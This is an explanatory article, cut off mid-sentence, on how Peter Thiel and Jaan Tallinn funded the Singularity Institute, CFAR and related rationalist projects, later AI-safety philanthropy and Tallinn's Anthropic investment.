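# Rationalist community networks and the funding of applied-rationality projects in the early 2010s

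## The rationalist community, its organisations and its need for money

The rationalist community is a loose movement that formed in the late 2000s around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, and around LessWrong, the blog and forum he founded in 2009. Its members wanted to reason better, and many also thought that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. In the early 2010s people from this circle set up or staffed several small nonprofits and companies. The nonprofits included the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, and Leverage Research, which studied psychology and ways of changing society. One of the companies, MetaMed, sold medical research to individual patients. The AI company DeepMind found early investors through the same contacts.

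Much of the money came from two men who had made fortunes in technology. Peter Thiel, an American investor, co-founded the payments company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was one of the founding engineers of the internet-calling service Skype. When they began donating, very few people were paid to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A few hundred thousand dollars could cover most of a year's costs at the Singularity Institute.

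### From Friendly AI to LessWrong

Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. He had never attended college, which Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* connects with both the originality and the arrogance of his writing. The institute's tax filing gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The idea of self-improving AI goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own design might quickly become far more intelligent than people. In the three years after the institute was founded, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky realised that such a machine would not necessarily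 follow human morality. Its designers would have to get its goals right beforehand, and a failure could be an existential risk, one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Few people came to help the institute, which worked mostly over the internet. In 2003 it cancelled its one large software project, a programming language for AI named Flare. Yudkowsky spent much of his time on SL4, a mailing list about future technology that he had started in 2000, where he grew frustrated with how other members argued. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, with little success. In April 2003, about six years before LessWrong began, he told the list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and he mentioned plans for a book on rationality that might attract such people.

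The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and held the first of its annual Singularity Summits at Stanford the next year. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson launched Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgement, with Yudkowsky as the other main writer. *Timeline of the rationality community* lists the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom among the early contributors. Yudkowsky's posts there grew into a long series of essays, the Sequences, which he finished in April 2009. By then he had his own site, LessWrong. A test version went live on 26 February 2009, and ordinary users could post from 5 March. According to *History of Less Wrong*, his old posts supplied the starting material, Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, and some of the first users came from SL4.

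Yudkowsky explained the detour in 2011. After years of failing to get others involved, he had decided that people needed the basics before they could follow the advanced arguments. His example was a choice between donating to AI research and to a charity for kittens with rare diseases. He thought donors would choose the kittens unless they knew about scope insensitivity (feeling much the same about a large harm as about a small one), the affect heuristic (judging an option by the feeling it arouses), and marginal expected utility (the good that one more dollar can be expected to do). He said that once he began to explain such things, the institute grew faster and attracted more interesting people.

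That is a founder's judgement of his own work, but some evidence supports it. Many of the institute's visiting fellows first came across it through LessWrong. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010, brought in money as well as readers. When the institute asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first heard of it, four named the novel. But not all readers took up the cause. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, 13.5 per cent of respondents chose unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to kill over 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, while 23 per cent chose an engineered pandemic. Environmental collapse also ranked above AI.

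### Two senses of rationality

In March 2009, days after LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky defined two kinds of rationality. Epistemic rationality is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and instrumental rationality is systematically achieving one's values, whatever they are. A commuter who believes the walk to the station takes ten minutes, times it for a week and changes her estimate to eighteen is being epistemically rational. If she then leaves home at eight to catch the 8:20, she is being instrumentally rational too, though many people correct such an estimate and still leave too late.

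Philosophers use "instrumental rationality" in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Yudkowsky put more weight on the result, and sometimes called this kind of rationality "winning".

Yudkowsky had a mathematical standard for each sense of rationality, probability theory for beliefs and decision theory for choices. In probability theory, Bill can't be more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz, because every jazz-playing accountant plays jazz. Yet people in psychological experiments often rate the combination as more likely. In decision theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Nobody can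 do these calculations for most real problems. Yudkowsky gave that as a reason for having a whole website rather than a page of axioms, since people need habits and techniques that bring them closer to the standard. The community called the attempt to find and teach such techniques "applied rationality".

It was unclear whether reading about bias made anyone less biased. The community's 2012 survey asked respondents to guess the birth year of Thomas Bayes, the clergyman behind the theorem, to within twenty years and to state how confident they were. Of those who were around 50 per cent confident, 17 per cent were right. About 210 long-standing and active users did no better than the rest. One question about an eighteenth-century date is weak evidence, and the previous year's results had looked good, but the result suggests that essays alone might not be enough. By then the institute had already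 run its first training camp, in the summer of 2011.

### How many people, and where they met

Surveys give the best idea of the community's size. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey*, a later discussion on the site, reports that 166 people responded in 2009, 1,090 in 2011 and 1,195 in 2012. Not all respondents were active members. *2011 Survey Results*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2011), reports that only 519 of that year's respondents posted on the site at all. In 2012 the figure was about 600. The surveys also missed people, including some who were close to the community but rarely read the forum. A separate count found 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments. These figures are consistent with a core of several hundred to perhaps 1,500 active people, with a larger readership around it.

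Members of the rationalist community were young and mostly not rich. In a 2012 survey, the median age was 26 and the median income was $35,000 a year. Two in five respondents were students, nearly nine in ten were men, and a little over half lived in the United States. Computing was by far the most common line of work.

Some of them also knew each other in person. By late 2012, 27 per cent of respondents had been to a meetup, typically an evening of discussion that a local volunteer announced online. *Excessive Navel Gazing*, a report on the Vancouver group, lists Washington, Seattle, Boston, New York, London, Oxford, Melbourne and Ottawa among the cities with strong communities, along with several in California. Nobody kept central attendance figures. In *Proposal* (2012), a discussion on the Washington group's mailing list, members considered having each person drop a slip with a private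 symbol into a bag, so that organisers could tell when someone had stopped coming without learning any names. One member replied that whoever kept the bag would easily work out which symbol belonged to whom.

Other members rented group houses together, where they put up visitors and often hosted the local meetup. The Bay Area had many of these houses, and Boston had one named Citadel. The Singularity Institute ran a similar programme from 2009, in which visiting fellows lived and worked with the staff for several weeks at a time. Someone who read an essay could therefore be attending meetups and then staying at the institute within months, and an investor who met one member could soon meet a dozen.

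Four people besides Yudkowsky are particularly important to what follows. Michael Vassar became president of the Singularity Institute in early 2009 and did much of its outreach until he left in 2012 for the company that became MetaMed. He wanted the institute to organise good thinkers to work on important problems outside AI as well. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, later co-founded and led CFAR. Julia Galef, a writer and co-host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, also co-founded CFAR and was its first president. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, belonged to the New York group, wrote for LessWrong and later helped run MetaMed.

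### What it cost, and who would not pay

The institute itself was cheap to run. Its staff put total expenses at around $500,000 a year, according to notes of a February 2011 conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). Yudkowsky earned $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer about $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. The fellows got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month, so the programme cost about $15,000 a month. Together, the salaries and the fellows programme come to roughly $406,000 a year, or four fifths of the budget. The Singularity Summit brought in slightly more than it cost.

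LessWrong's readers could not fund even this. Respondents to the 2012 survey reported giving an average of $309 a year to the institute and CFAR, or nearly $300,000 across the 961 who answered. But at least three quarters of them had given nothing, so a few large gifts must account for most of the total. *SIAI* (2011), a study of the institute's tax filings by a LessWrong user with no ties to it, found that Thiel and several other big donors supplied most of its revenue, though its donor base was broadening.

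Universities and research agencies were an unlikely source of money. An academic grant usually goes to someone with a doctorate and publications, after established researchers in the same field have judged the proposal. Yudkowsky had no degree, and there was no established field of Friendly AI researchers to judge his proposals. He blamed academic incentives, arguing that people choose work that will reliably yield another paper, which a frightening, ill-defined problem will not. Others blamed the institute. In November 2011 a LessWrong commenter asked its leadership what they would do about its reputation for sloppy work, which the commenter thought was partly deserved, and wrote that "essentially no academics" believed it was producing high-quality research. These explanations could both be true. Academics did not ignore the subject altogether, since the 2009 edition of the standard AI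 textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Friendly AI and mentioned Yudkowsky.

Many charitable foundations want to see results before they give, and an institute trying to make a not-yet-invented machine safe had little to show them. Even people who took the danger seriously held back. GiveWell (2010) wrote of "enormous risks and upsides" from AI and regretted that so many people laughed the topic off, yet did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Its view mattered because it was influential among effective altruists, people who use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and they were the likeliest donors outside the institute's own circle. Doubts remained in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, gave the institute $500,000 while stating "strong reservations" about its technical research.

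Weak management cannot have helped either. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, equal to close to a quarter of the institute's annual spending in 2011. The institute recovered part of the money through legal action and made her its chief compliance officer.

### Gifts and seed investments

That left wealthy individuals, who could decide quickly and answered to no review panel. They could pay in two ways, which gave them very different rights.

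An American charity like the Singularity Institute has no owners, and its board of directors decides how to spend the money and may not hand out profits. A donor can attach conditions to a gift and may get a tax deduction, but has no claim on anything the charity later produces. Donors may also receive a title. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the Wikipedia article from that April, lists Thiel as a member of the advisory board, a position that normally carries no vote. Donors influence a charity mainly through the prospect of further gifts, and their influence is strong when few others would replace the money. A matching grant, in which the donor promises a dollar for each dollar that others give up to a limit, slightly reduces this influence by giving the charity a reason to find more supporters. Both Thiel and Tallinn offered the institute matching grants.

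A seed investment is early money for a company in return for a share of it. Suppose an investor pays $500,000 for a tenth of a new company, and a larger firm later buys the company for $50 million. The investor's tenth would bring in $5 million, or in practice somewhat less, because later fundraising creates new shares and shrinks existing shareholders' portions. If the company fails, creditors are paid first and the investor usually loses everything.

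Shares normally carry votes, and a seed investor can also negotiate for regular financial reports, a right to invest again later or a seat on the board. An investor with a tenth of the votes cannot use those votes alone to block a sale that the other owners want or make the founders change course. Someone who invests in a company because they fear what it is building gets a hearing from the founders and early news of their progress, but the money also helps the founders build it faster.

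## Peter Thiel's support for the Singularity Institute

Thiel first supported the Singularity Institute with a grant that matched up to $100,000 in donations between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* treats this "Singularity Challenge" as a success and as the start of several years of support. The institute was tiny at the time, with a balance of about $32,450 at the end of 2004, less than a third of the amount Thiel offered to match.

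### Checking the sums

In May 2007 the institute held a larger drive, and press reports said Thiel put up half of a $400,000 matching fund. *SIAI*, the 2011 study of the institute's tax filings, lists only $125,000 from Thiel that year, along with $123,000 from Robert F. Zahra Jr and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel's and Cartmell's gifts total exactly $200,000, so the press may have credited Thiel with a pledge that the two donors shared. Some of Thiel's money could also have arrived in another tax year. The evidence for the 2006 gift is weaker because *SIAI* bases it on information from the institute rather than a filing.

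In February 2011, the institute's staff told GiveWell in conversation that Thiel had given roughly $250,000 over the past year, out of a total income of roughly $500,000 to $700,000. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which compiles the institute's tax returns under the name it adopted in 2013, gives more exact income figures.

| Year | Donations | Income from programmes | Total income | Spending |
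|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |

The totals for 2012 and 2013 also include about $330,000 and $370,000 from selling assets.

If Thiel's $250,000 all arrived in 2010, it made up a third of that year's donations and 27 per cent of total income. The staff's estimates would put his share between 36 and 50 per cent. Without his money, the institute would still have had about $665,000 to cover spending of $645,000. It could have got through the year, but with almost nothing left for hiring, and its reserves at the end of 2010 covered only about eight months of spending. The institute had depended on him far more in 2006.

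*Top Contributors*, an April 2026 donor list from MIRI, as the institute is now known, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000. Thiel does much of his giving through the foundation. The gifts of 2006, 2007 and 2010 come to $475,000, or 29 per cent of the total, so most of the money must have come at other times. The total may slightly overstate the foundation's own giving, because MIRI counts matching funds attracted by the gifts of active donors, and it is unclear whether it does the same for past donors. The full $1,627,000 would have paid for about two and a half years of the institute's work at its 2010 rate of spending. It is almost the same as Tallinn's total and about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy later gave.

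These were small amounts for Thiel, and the institute had much more to lose than he did if they fell out. The Thiel Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2015) lists charitable spending of $5.2 million in 2010 and about $43 million from 2009 to 2014. Even if all the money for the institute had been given in those six years, it would have been less than 4 per cent of the total. In September 2006 alone, Thiel pledged more than twice as much to anti-ageing research as he gave the institute in total. By 2011 he had reportedly also given $1.25 million to the Seasteading Institute, which aims to found self-governing communities at sea. Within the rationalists' circle, he put $500,000 into MetaMed and supported Leverage Research.

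### What a matching grant adds

If someone planned to give the institute $100 in January 2006, Thiel's match would turn the gift into $200, so each dollar the institute received would cost the donor fifty cents. Some people respond to a match by giving more, but others may give less, because $50 now does what they had wanted $100 to do. The deadline also brings forward gifts that people would have made later in the year, which helps a charity that is short of cash but doesn't increase the total it receives.

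The effect of the match depends on what Thiel would have done otherwise. Suppose small donors would have given $60,000 on their own, and the match raised this to $100,000, so that the institute received $200,000 including Thiel's contribution. If Thiel would have given nothing without the match, it brought in $140,000 of new money, $100,000 of it from Thiel. But if he would have given $100,000 anyway, the institute would have had $160,000 without the match, which therefore added only $40,000. In that case, a small donor who believed that giving $100 brought the institute $200 was mistaken, because Thiel would have given his half regardless.

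Thiel's match was also capped, so once other people's gifts reached $100,000, an extra $100 attracted nothing. Even a donor who gave on the first day may only have used matching money that a later donor would have claimed. An individual's gift increased the amount Thiel paid only if the drive would otherwise have fallen short. Since the 2006 challenge seems to have met its target, many of its donors may have had less effect than they thought.

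Thiel kept giving for years, which suggests he wanted to support the institute with or without a match. There is also little sign that the challenges created a large base of small donors. *SIAI* attributes the growth in donations from 2006 to new big donors. Its author had expected the institute to live on many small gifts and wrote that he "must have been out to lunch." Thiel's name may have mattered more than the matching terms, since a well-known investor's support could reassure other wealthy people. By 2011 the institute's staff were citing Thiel as one of their two most important endorsements.

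### The Singularity Summits

Thiel also founded the Singularity Summit with the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had recently been a bestseller. The institute ran the conference annually from 2006 to 2012. The "singularity" in its name is a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and technological change becomes very hard to predict. The first Summit took place at Stanford in May 2006, and later ones took place in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. Thiel took part in the first and again in 2011.

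At the 2009 Summit in New York, Yudkowsky spoke about how cognitive biases distort thinking about giant risks, and Anna Salamon spoke about how to shape an "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's idea of a machine that rapidly improves itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, then the institute's director of research, described a route to general AI through virtual pets and robot children. The audience included futurists, science-fiction writers, people hoping to live for centuries, members of the LessWrong community, and wealthy people whom the institute had little other way of meeting. The founders of DeepMind approached Thiel around the 2010 Summit.

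Admission to the Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began charging fees and accepting sponsors. The 2007 event cost $101,577, equal to most of what Thiel gave that year. The conference first made a surplus in 2010, and by 2011 fees and sponsorship brought in nearly 30 per cent of the institute's income. The institute then sold the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company that Kurzweil had co-founded. That sale probably explains at least part of the asset sales of 2012 and 2013, and the collapse in programme income to $1,203.

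It is unclear how much support the Summits won for the institute's mission. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, observed in 2011 that many impressive people spoke there but that few explicitly endorsed the institute's goals or its ability to reach them. Famous speakers brought publicity, and *Time* and the *Guardian* covered the event, but a speaker could give a talk on robotics without agreeing that AI might kill everyone.

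In late 2010 Thiel held an event in San Francisco, "Breakthrough Philanthropy", where the Singularity Institute and seven other nonprofits with radical ideas about technology and society pitched to potential donors. The Institute took part in a similar event, "Fast Forward", in December 2011. Both events gave it access to Thiel's contacts and presented its work as one of several bold bets on future technology, although Yudkowsky by then saw AI mainly as a danger.

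### Karnofsky's criticism and the replies

Karnofsky was a different kind of potential supporter, who wanted evidence that a donation would do good. He decided against recommending the institute in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) and gave his reasons in the comments below that post. He thought the arguments he had heard for charities working on existential risk would have sounded equally good regardless of who was doing the work or what they proposed to do. He preferred projects that expected visible results within a few years, because the people running them could then find out if they were wrong.

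Karnofsky also objected to an argument he called "Pascal's Mugging", Yudkowsky's term for a puzzle in which a stranger threatens to cause an astronomical number of deaths unless you hand over five dollars. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number of deaths is large enough, even a tiny probability that it is real seems to make paying worthwhile. Karnofsky felt that some people defended donations to the institute in the same way.

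Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, replied that a small chance of success is often a good enough reason to act. In some states a single vote has roughly a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting isn't foolish. Cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, about 70 million people already alive. An effort with a one in ten million chance of achieving that would save an average of seven. Beckstead admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because millions of other people vote and very few were working on existential risk.

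Karnofsky answered that he would act on a low probability if he had confidence in the numbers. He would, for example, pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths, which is one death on average. But he had no number he trusted for the institute's chances of success, and multiplying a guess by an enormous payoff would still give only a guess. The institute's staff didn't defend the argument either, telling him in February 2011 that others might invoke Pascal's Mugging on its behalf, "but we don't".

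Most of that February conversation was about the institute's competence. Karnofsky saw no patents, no commercial products and few publications, and those were in philosophy. He argued that if the staff had unusual insight, they should be able to achieve something others had tried and failed to do. They replied that they had often changed direction, as when they gave up the programming language Flare, and that they were now trying to publish in academic journals. Michael Vassar also wanted to bring recognised experts together to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, which would show that the institute's way of thinking worked outside AI.

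Karnofsky suggested building something useful and harmless, such as software for speech recognition or translation. The staff were reluctant because techniques that also helped with general AI could bring a dangerous system closer. Karnofsky doubted that this risk outweighed the benefits. The staff's worry was reasonable, since in 2017 Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind later large language models.

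When Karnofsky asked about endorsements, the Singularity Institute's staff named Thiel and Tallinn. Both were successful, but neither was an AI researcher, so their support was weak evidence of the quality of the technical work. The staff also told him that they had no immediate plans for more funding, which made it odd to ask whether GiveWell should send new donors. By January 2012 they had indicated that they could use more money, but according to Karnofsky they had not shown much interest in explaining how they would use it.

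In May 2012 Karnofsky published a much longer critique on LessWrong that also addressed the institute's ideas about AI. Yudkowsky wanted to give a very powerful AI a goal that would be safe for it to pursue. Karnofsky thought this extraordinarily dangerous even if experts believed they had proved the goal safe, because one mistake in their theory could be fatal. He preferred what he called a tool, such as Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but lets the driver decide whether to follow it. An agent would carry out its plan itself. Karnofsky argued that the institute had neglected the possibility of very capable tools, and that its forecast of disaster relied on a long chain of specific assumptions. He also repeated his doubts about the organisation, including its belief that its members were unusually rational.

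Yudkowsky replied the next month. He argued that nobody could check every consequence of a superhuman plan for, say, curing a disease, the way a driver can check a route. To offer only plans that people would actually want, the tool would need an accurate model of what they cared about, and creating one was much of the original problem. He added that tool AI was one proposal among many, and that the world needed specialists who could compare them. His argument is strong for plans too complicated for people to understand, but weaker for simpler uses, where someone can still refuse a bad suggestion.

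The institute accepted more of the criticism of its management. Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in 2011, agreed in his reply that it had been badly run in several respects but argued that it was already improving. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits him with making it more professional and improving its relations with donors. Under Muehlhauser the institute replaced most of its public outreach with mathematical research and built closer ties with effective altruists. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists yearly reviews by independent accountants starting with the 2012 accounts, a sensible precaution after the 2009 theft. Between 2012 and 2013 donations rose by about a third while spending fell by nearly half, partly because the institute no longer had to pay for a Summit. Karnofsky's long critique can't have caused all of these reforms, since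 some began before it.

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which hesitantly made its first grant to the institute in 2016, then gave it $3.75 million in 2017. By April 2026, Open Philanthropy had given $15.9 million, more than any other donor on MIRI's list.

### From donor to critic

The date of Thiel's last gift is uncertain. MIRI lists the Thiel Foundation under past contributors, a category for donors who gave less than $500 in the previous five years, so any substantial support had ended by 2021. It probably ended much earlier. A Southern Methodist University speaker biography, apparently written for the 2014–15 lecture season, still described Thiel as funding "the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute". The institute had dropped that name in 2013, so the biography may have been out of date.

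Thiel has dated his disillusionment to around 2015. At the Oxford Union in January 2023, he recalled that the institute's people had set out to build an AI with at least human ability and to make sure it was friendly. Later, he said, they no longer seemed to be working very hard on it. He said they had gone from transhumanists to Luddites over fifteen years, having started out wanting to use technology to overcome human limits.

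This account is partly right. The institute's official purpose until 2006 was to create a self-improving AI, and in February 2011 its staff still hoped to build one, at a cost of several million dollars a year, once they had the right theory and team. A donor who wanted advanced AI soon could reasonably have thought he was helping to pay for it. But the institute always intended that AI to be "Friendly", and Yudkowsky had been warning for years about AI that was not. When Thiel gave money in 2011, the institute would not even work on translation software, for fear of bringing dangerous AI sooner.

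By 2025 Thiel was describing Yudkowsky's position as a threat to civilisation. The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (10 October 2025) was based on recordings of four off-the-record lectures Thiel gave in San Francisco. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world before its end. According to The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?*, Thiel's version is someone who talks constantly about existential threats and brings in a totalitarian world government to prevent them.

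In the opening lecture, on 15 September, Thiel said that people of earlier centuries would have pictured the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but that in the twenty-first century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer" (the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky). According to Reason (2025), he added Nick Bostrom in the second lecture and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government. Thiel therefore presented Yudkowsky as an example of the type and as a follower, but did not claim that he was the Antichrist. Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026 and has since co-written a second essay on the theme for the Catholic-leaning journal *First Things*, Fortune (2026) reports.

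Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* pointed out that Thiel was partly responsible for Yudkowsky's career. That is fair for the years just after 2005, when the institute had very little other money. The article also quotes arguments Yudkowsky made in 2025, in *The Atlantic* and while promoting his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wanted an international treaty to stop all companies at once from racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because current methods give nobody enough control over how such a system would turn out.

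Thiel is right that Yudkowsky wants governments to act together to stop a technology, but wrong to extend this to all science. They mainly disagree about which danger is greater. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, which would justify very strict international enforcement. Thiel fears that any authority strong enough to enforce such a ban everywhere could also become a world dictatorship, and he told an Oxford audience in 2023 that such a dictatorship might be worse than Armageddon.

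## Jaan Tallinn's giving and investing

Tallinn gave the Singularity Institute about as much as Thiel did, and he still shares its main fear. According to *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026), he told the BBC in December 2026 that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people failed to keep AI under control. By then he was the richest person in Estonia, mostly because of his shares in Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI.

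### From Skype to Yudkowsky's essays

Tallinn grew up in Soviet-ruled Estonia and studied theoretical physics at the University of Tartu, where he wrote a thesis on crossing interstellar distances by warping spacetime. With two schoolmates he founded a software company, Bluemoon. Its game Kosmonaut was the first Estonian game to sell abroad and earned them $5,000. By 1999 the company was near bankruptcy, so the three took remote jobs with the Swedish telecoms firm Tele2 at $330 a day each. Their project failed, but two former Tele2 employees, Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis, then asked Tallinn to work on Kazaa, a program for sharing files directly between users' computers. Around 2003 the team reused that technology for Skype. Tallinn sold his shares when eBay bought the company in 2005.

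Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009. He later recalled that the essays caught his attention with the idea that an era in which "the human brain has been the main shaper of the future" was ending. He wrote to Yudkowsky, and the two talked for several hours at a café near San Francisco airport. Afterwards Tallinn sent the Singularity Institute $5,000.

The timing may help explain why Tallinn and Thiel ended up with such different views of the institute. Thiel first gave money while it still officially aimed to build an AI. Tallinn discovered it through Yudkowsky's later essays, so he had less reason to be disappointed when it didn't build one.

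Tallinn went on to make larger gifts. Around New Year 2011, he and Edwin Evans, who ran a small mobile-software company, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations to the institute. An even split would have cost Tallinn $62,500, or about 9 per cent of the donations the institute received in 2011. By April 2026 MIRI credited him with over $1.6 million. That total, a little under $100,000 a year since 2009, includes matching funds that his gifts attracted, so he may have given less himself.

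### The Cambridge centre

In 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. Tallinn told him that in his more pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an accident involving AI than of cancer or heart disease. Each of those diseases causes a large share of deaths in rich countries, so this was a startling claim from an engineer. *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026), an article in Деловые ведомости, the Russian-language sister paper of the Estonian business daily Äripäev, similarly reports that Tallinn that year put the chance of human extinction from an AI catastrophe in double-digit percentages.

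Price brought in Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, who had written in 2003 that civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century. In 2012 the three men founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Tallinn gave about $200,000 to start it. The centre studied engineered diseases and other dangers as well as AI. This suited Tallinn, who also worried about synthetic biology, nanotechnology and technologies nobody had thought of yet.

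At Cambridge, Tallinn's $200,000 helped attach the subject to a famous university and to two scholars whom other academics already respected. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had neither, and the same sum would have covered less than two months of its spending in 2012. It is hard to think of another gift of this size from the rationalist circle that bought as much standing. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave £10 million for a related Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, headed by Price. Tallinn's gift was only partly responsible for this, since Rees had been warning about such risks for years and interest in AI had grown a great deal since 2012.

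Tallinn was also chairman of MetaMed and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk. He gave $482,000 to the Pragmatist Foundation, whose founders want people to have more children. Among his dealings with effective altruists, he reportedly lent about $100 million to Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded, and called most of it back in 2018. The firm collapsed four years later in a fraud for which a jury convicted Bankman-Fried.

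### Buying shares in what he feared

Tallinn also invested in companies that were trying to build the technology he worried about. DeepMind was the first important case. He has said that such investments are a way to gain influence and information, which a charity outside the company has little of.

One objection to Tallinn's investment is that the company spends the money on building AI faster, and a well-known investor's name attracts other investors. If the technology is as dangerous as Tallinn believes, speeding it up by a few months could do more harm than he could undo by raising concerns as a shareholder.

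Tallinn's money does less to speed up a company's work if the company could have raised it elsewhere, but it also gives him less influence. If a start-up needs $10 million and a second investor is ready to supply all of it, Tallinn's $10 million hardly speeds up the work, and it replaces money from someone who may not care about safety at all. But founders who can easily replace an investor have little reason to do what he asks. If they can't replace him, he has real leverage, but his money also did a lot to get the company going. An investor can avoid this trade-off only by getting concessions that outlast his importance, such as a safety rule in the company's founding documents, while the founders still need him.

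The case for investing to get information is stronger, because even a small shareholder can learn something. But the investor has to be able to use what he learns. He may owe the company confidentiality, and a warning he can't share is of little use to governments or to researchers elsewhere.

### The Anthropic investment

Anthropic was Tallinn's largest test of this approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues founded it after leaving OpenAI, largely because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. In May 2021 Anthropic announced its first large funding round, $124 million led by Tallinn. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms that the other investors accept, so Tallinn had more say than most shareholders get, while the company was still small.

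Tallinn was uneasy about his investment in Anthropic. In 2023 he said it was great to have a company focused on safety, but added, "On the other hand, this is proliferation." He meant that the world now had one more organisation building dangerous systems. He thought Anthropic was more careful than its competitors, but he wasn't sure that anyone, including Anthropic, should be doing the work. By then he had also concluded that his investments had failed to make AI development safe.

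Tallinn's public positions moved further from Anthropic's business. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all AI laboratories, including Anthropic, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That July, *Time* quoted him as saying he had not yet met anyone at such a laboratory who put the risk of the next model "blowing up the planet" below 1 per cent. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe.

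In his BBC interview, Tallinn argued that AI was improving exponentially because AI now helps to build AI. "That process needs to stop," he said. He said people could keep using existing models during a moratorium, and he welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Tallinn is a shareholder in Anthropic but has not persuaded the company to stop training. That week its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI, based partly on how well a model predicts text before its later training. Dina reports that Kaplan replied that a limit on this measure alone could push companies towards riskier ways of training.

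### What the stake is worth, and what it can do

Anthropic went public in November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each and, together with a private sale, raised $107.3 billion, the most in any IPO, according to *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026). After the first week of trading, the company was worth $1.6 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026).

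Estimates of Tallinn's wealth rose with the value of his Anthropic stake. In September, Деловые ведомости's *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции* (2026) reported that Äripäev's annual list of rich Estonians ranked him first with €10.3 billion, counting his share of Anthropic for the first time. Two months later, Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) gave a figure of €15.5 billion, or about $17 billion, and *Forbes* soon estimated more than $20 billion.

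These figures are journalists' estimates of everything he owns, but they set rough limits on his Anthropic stake. If all $20 billion were in Anthropic, he would hold about 1.25 per cent of the company. The people who compile the Estonian list said that Anthropic made up the lion's share of his assets, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*. If that means at least half of the lower estimate, he holds at least 0.5 per cent, worth some $8.5 billion. Even if he had supplied the whole $124 million raised in the 2021 round and bought nothing later, his money would have grown about seventyfold.

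A stake of this size gives him almost no control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the American securities regulator in October, describes several kinds of share:

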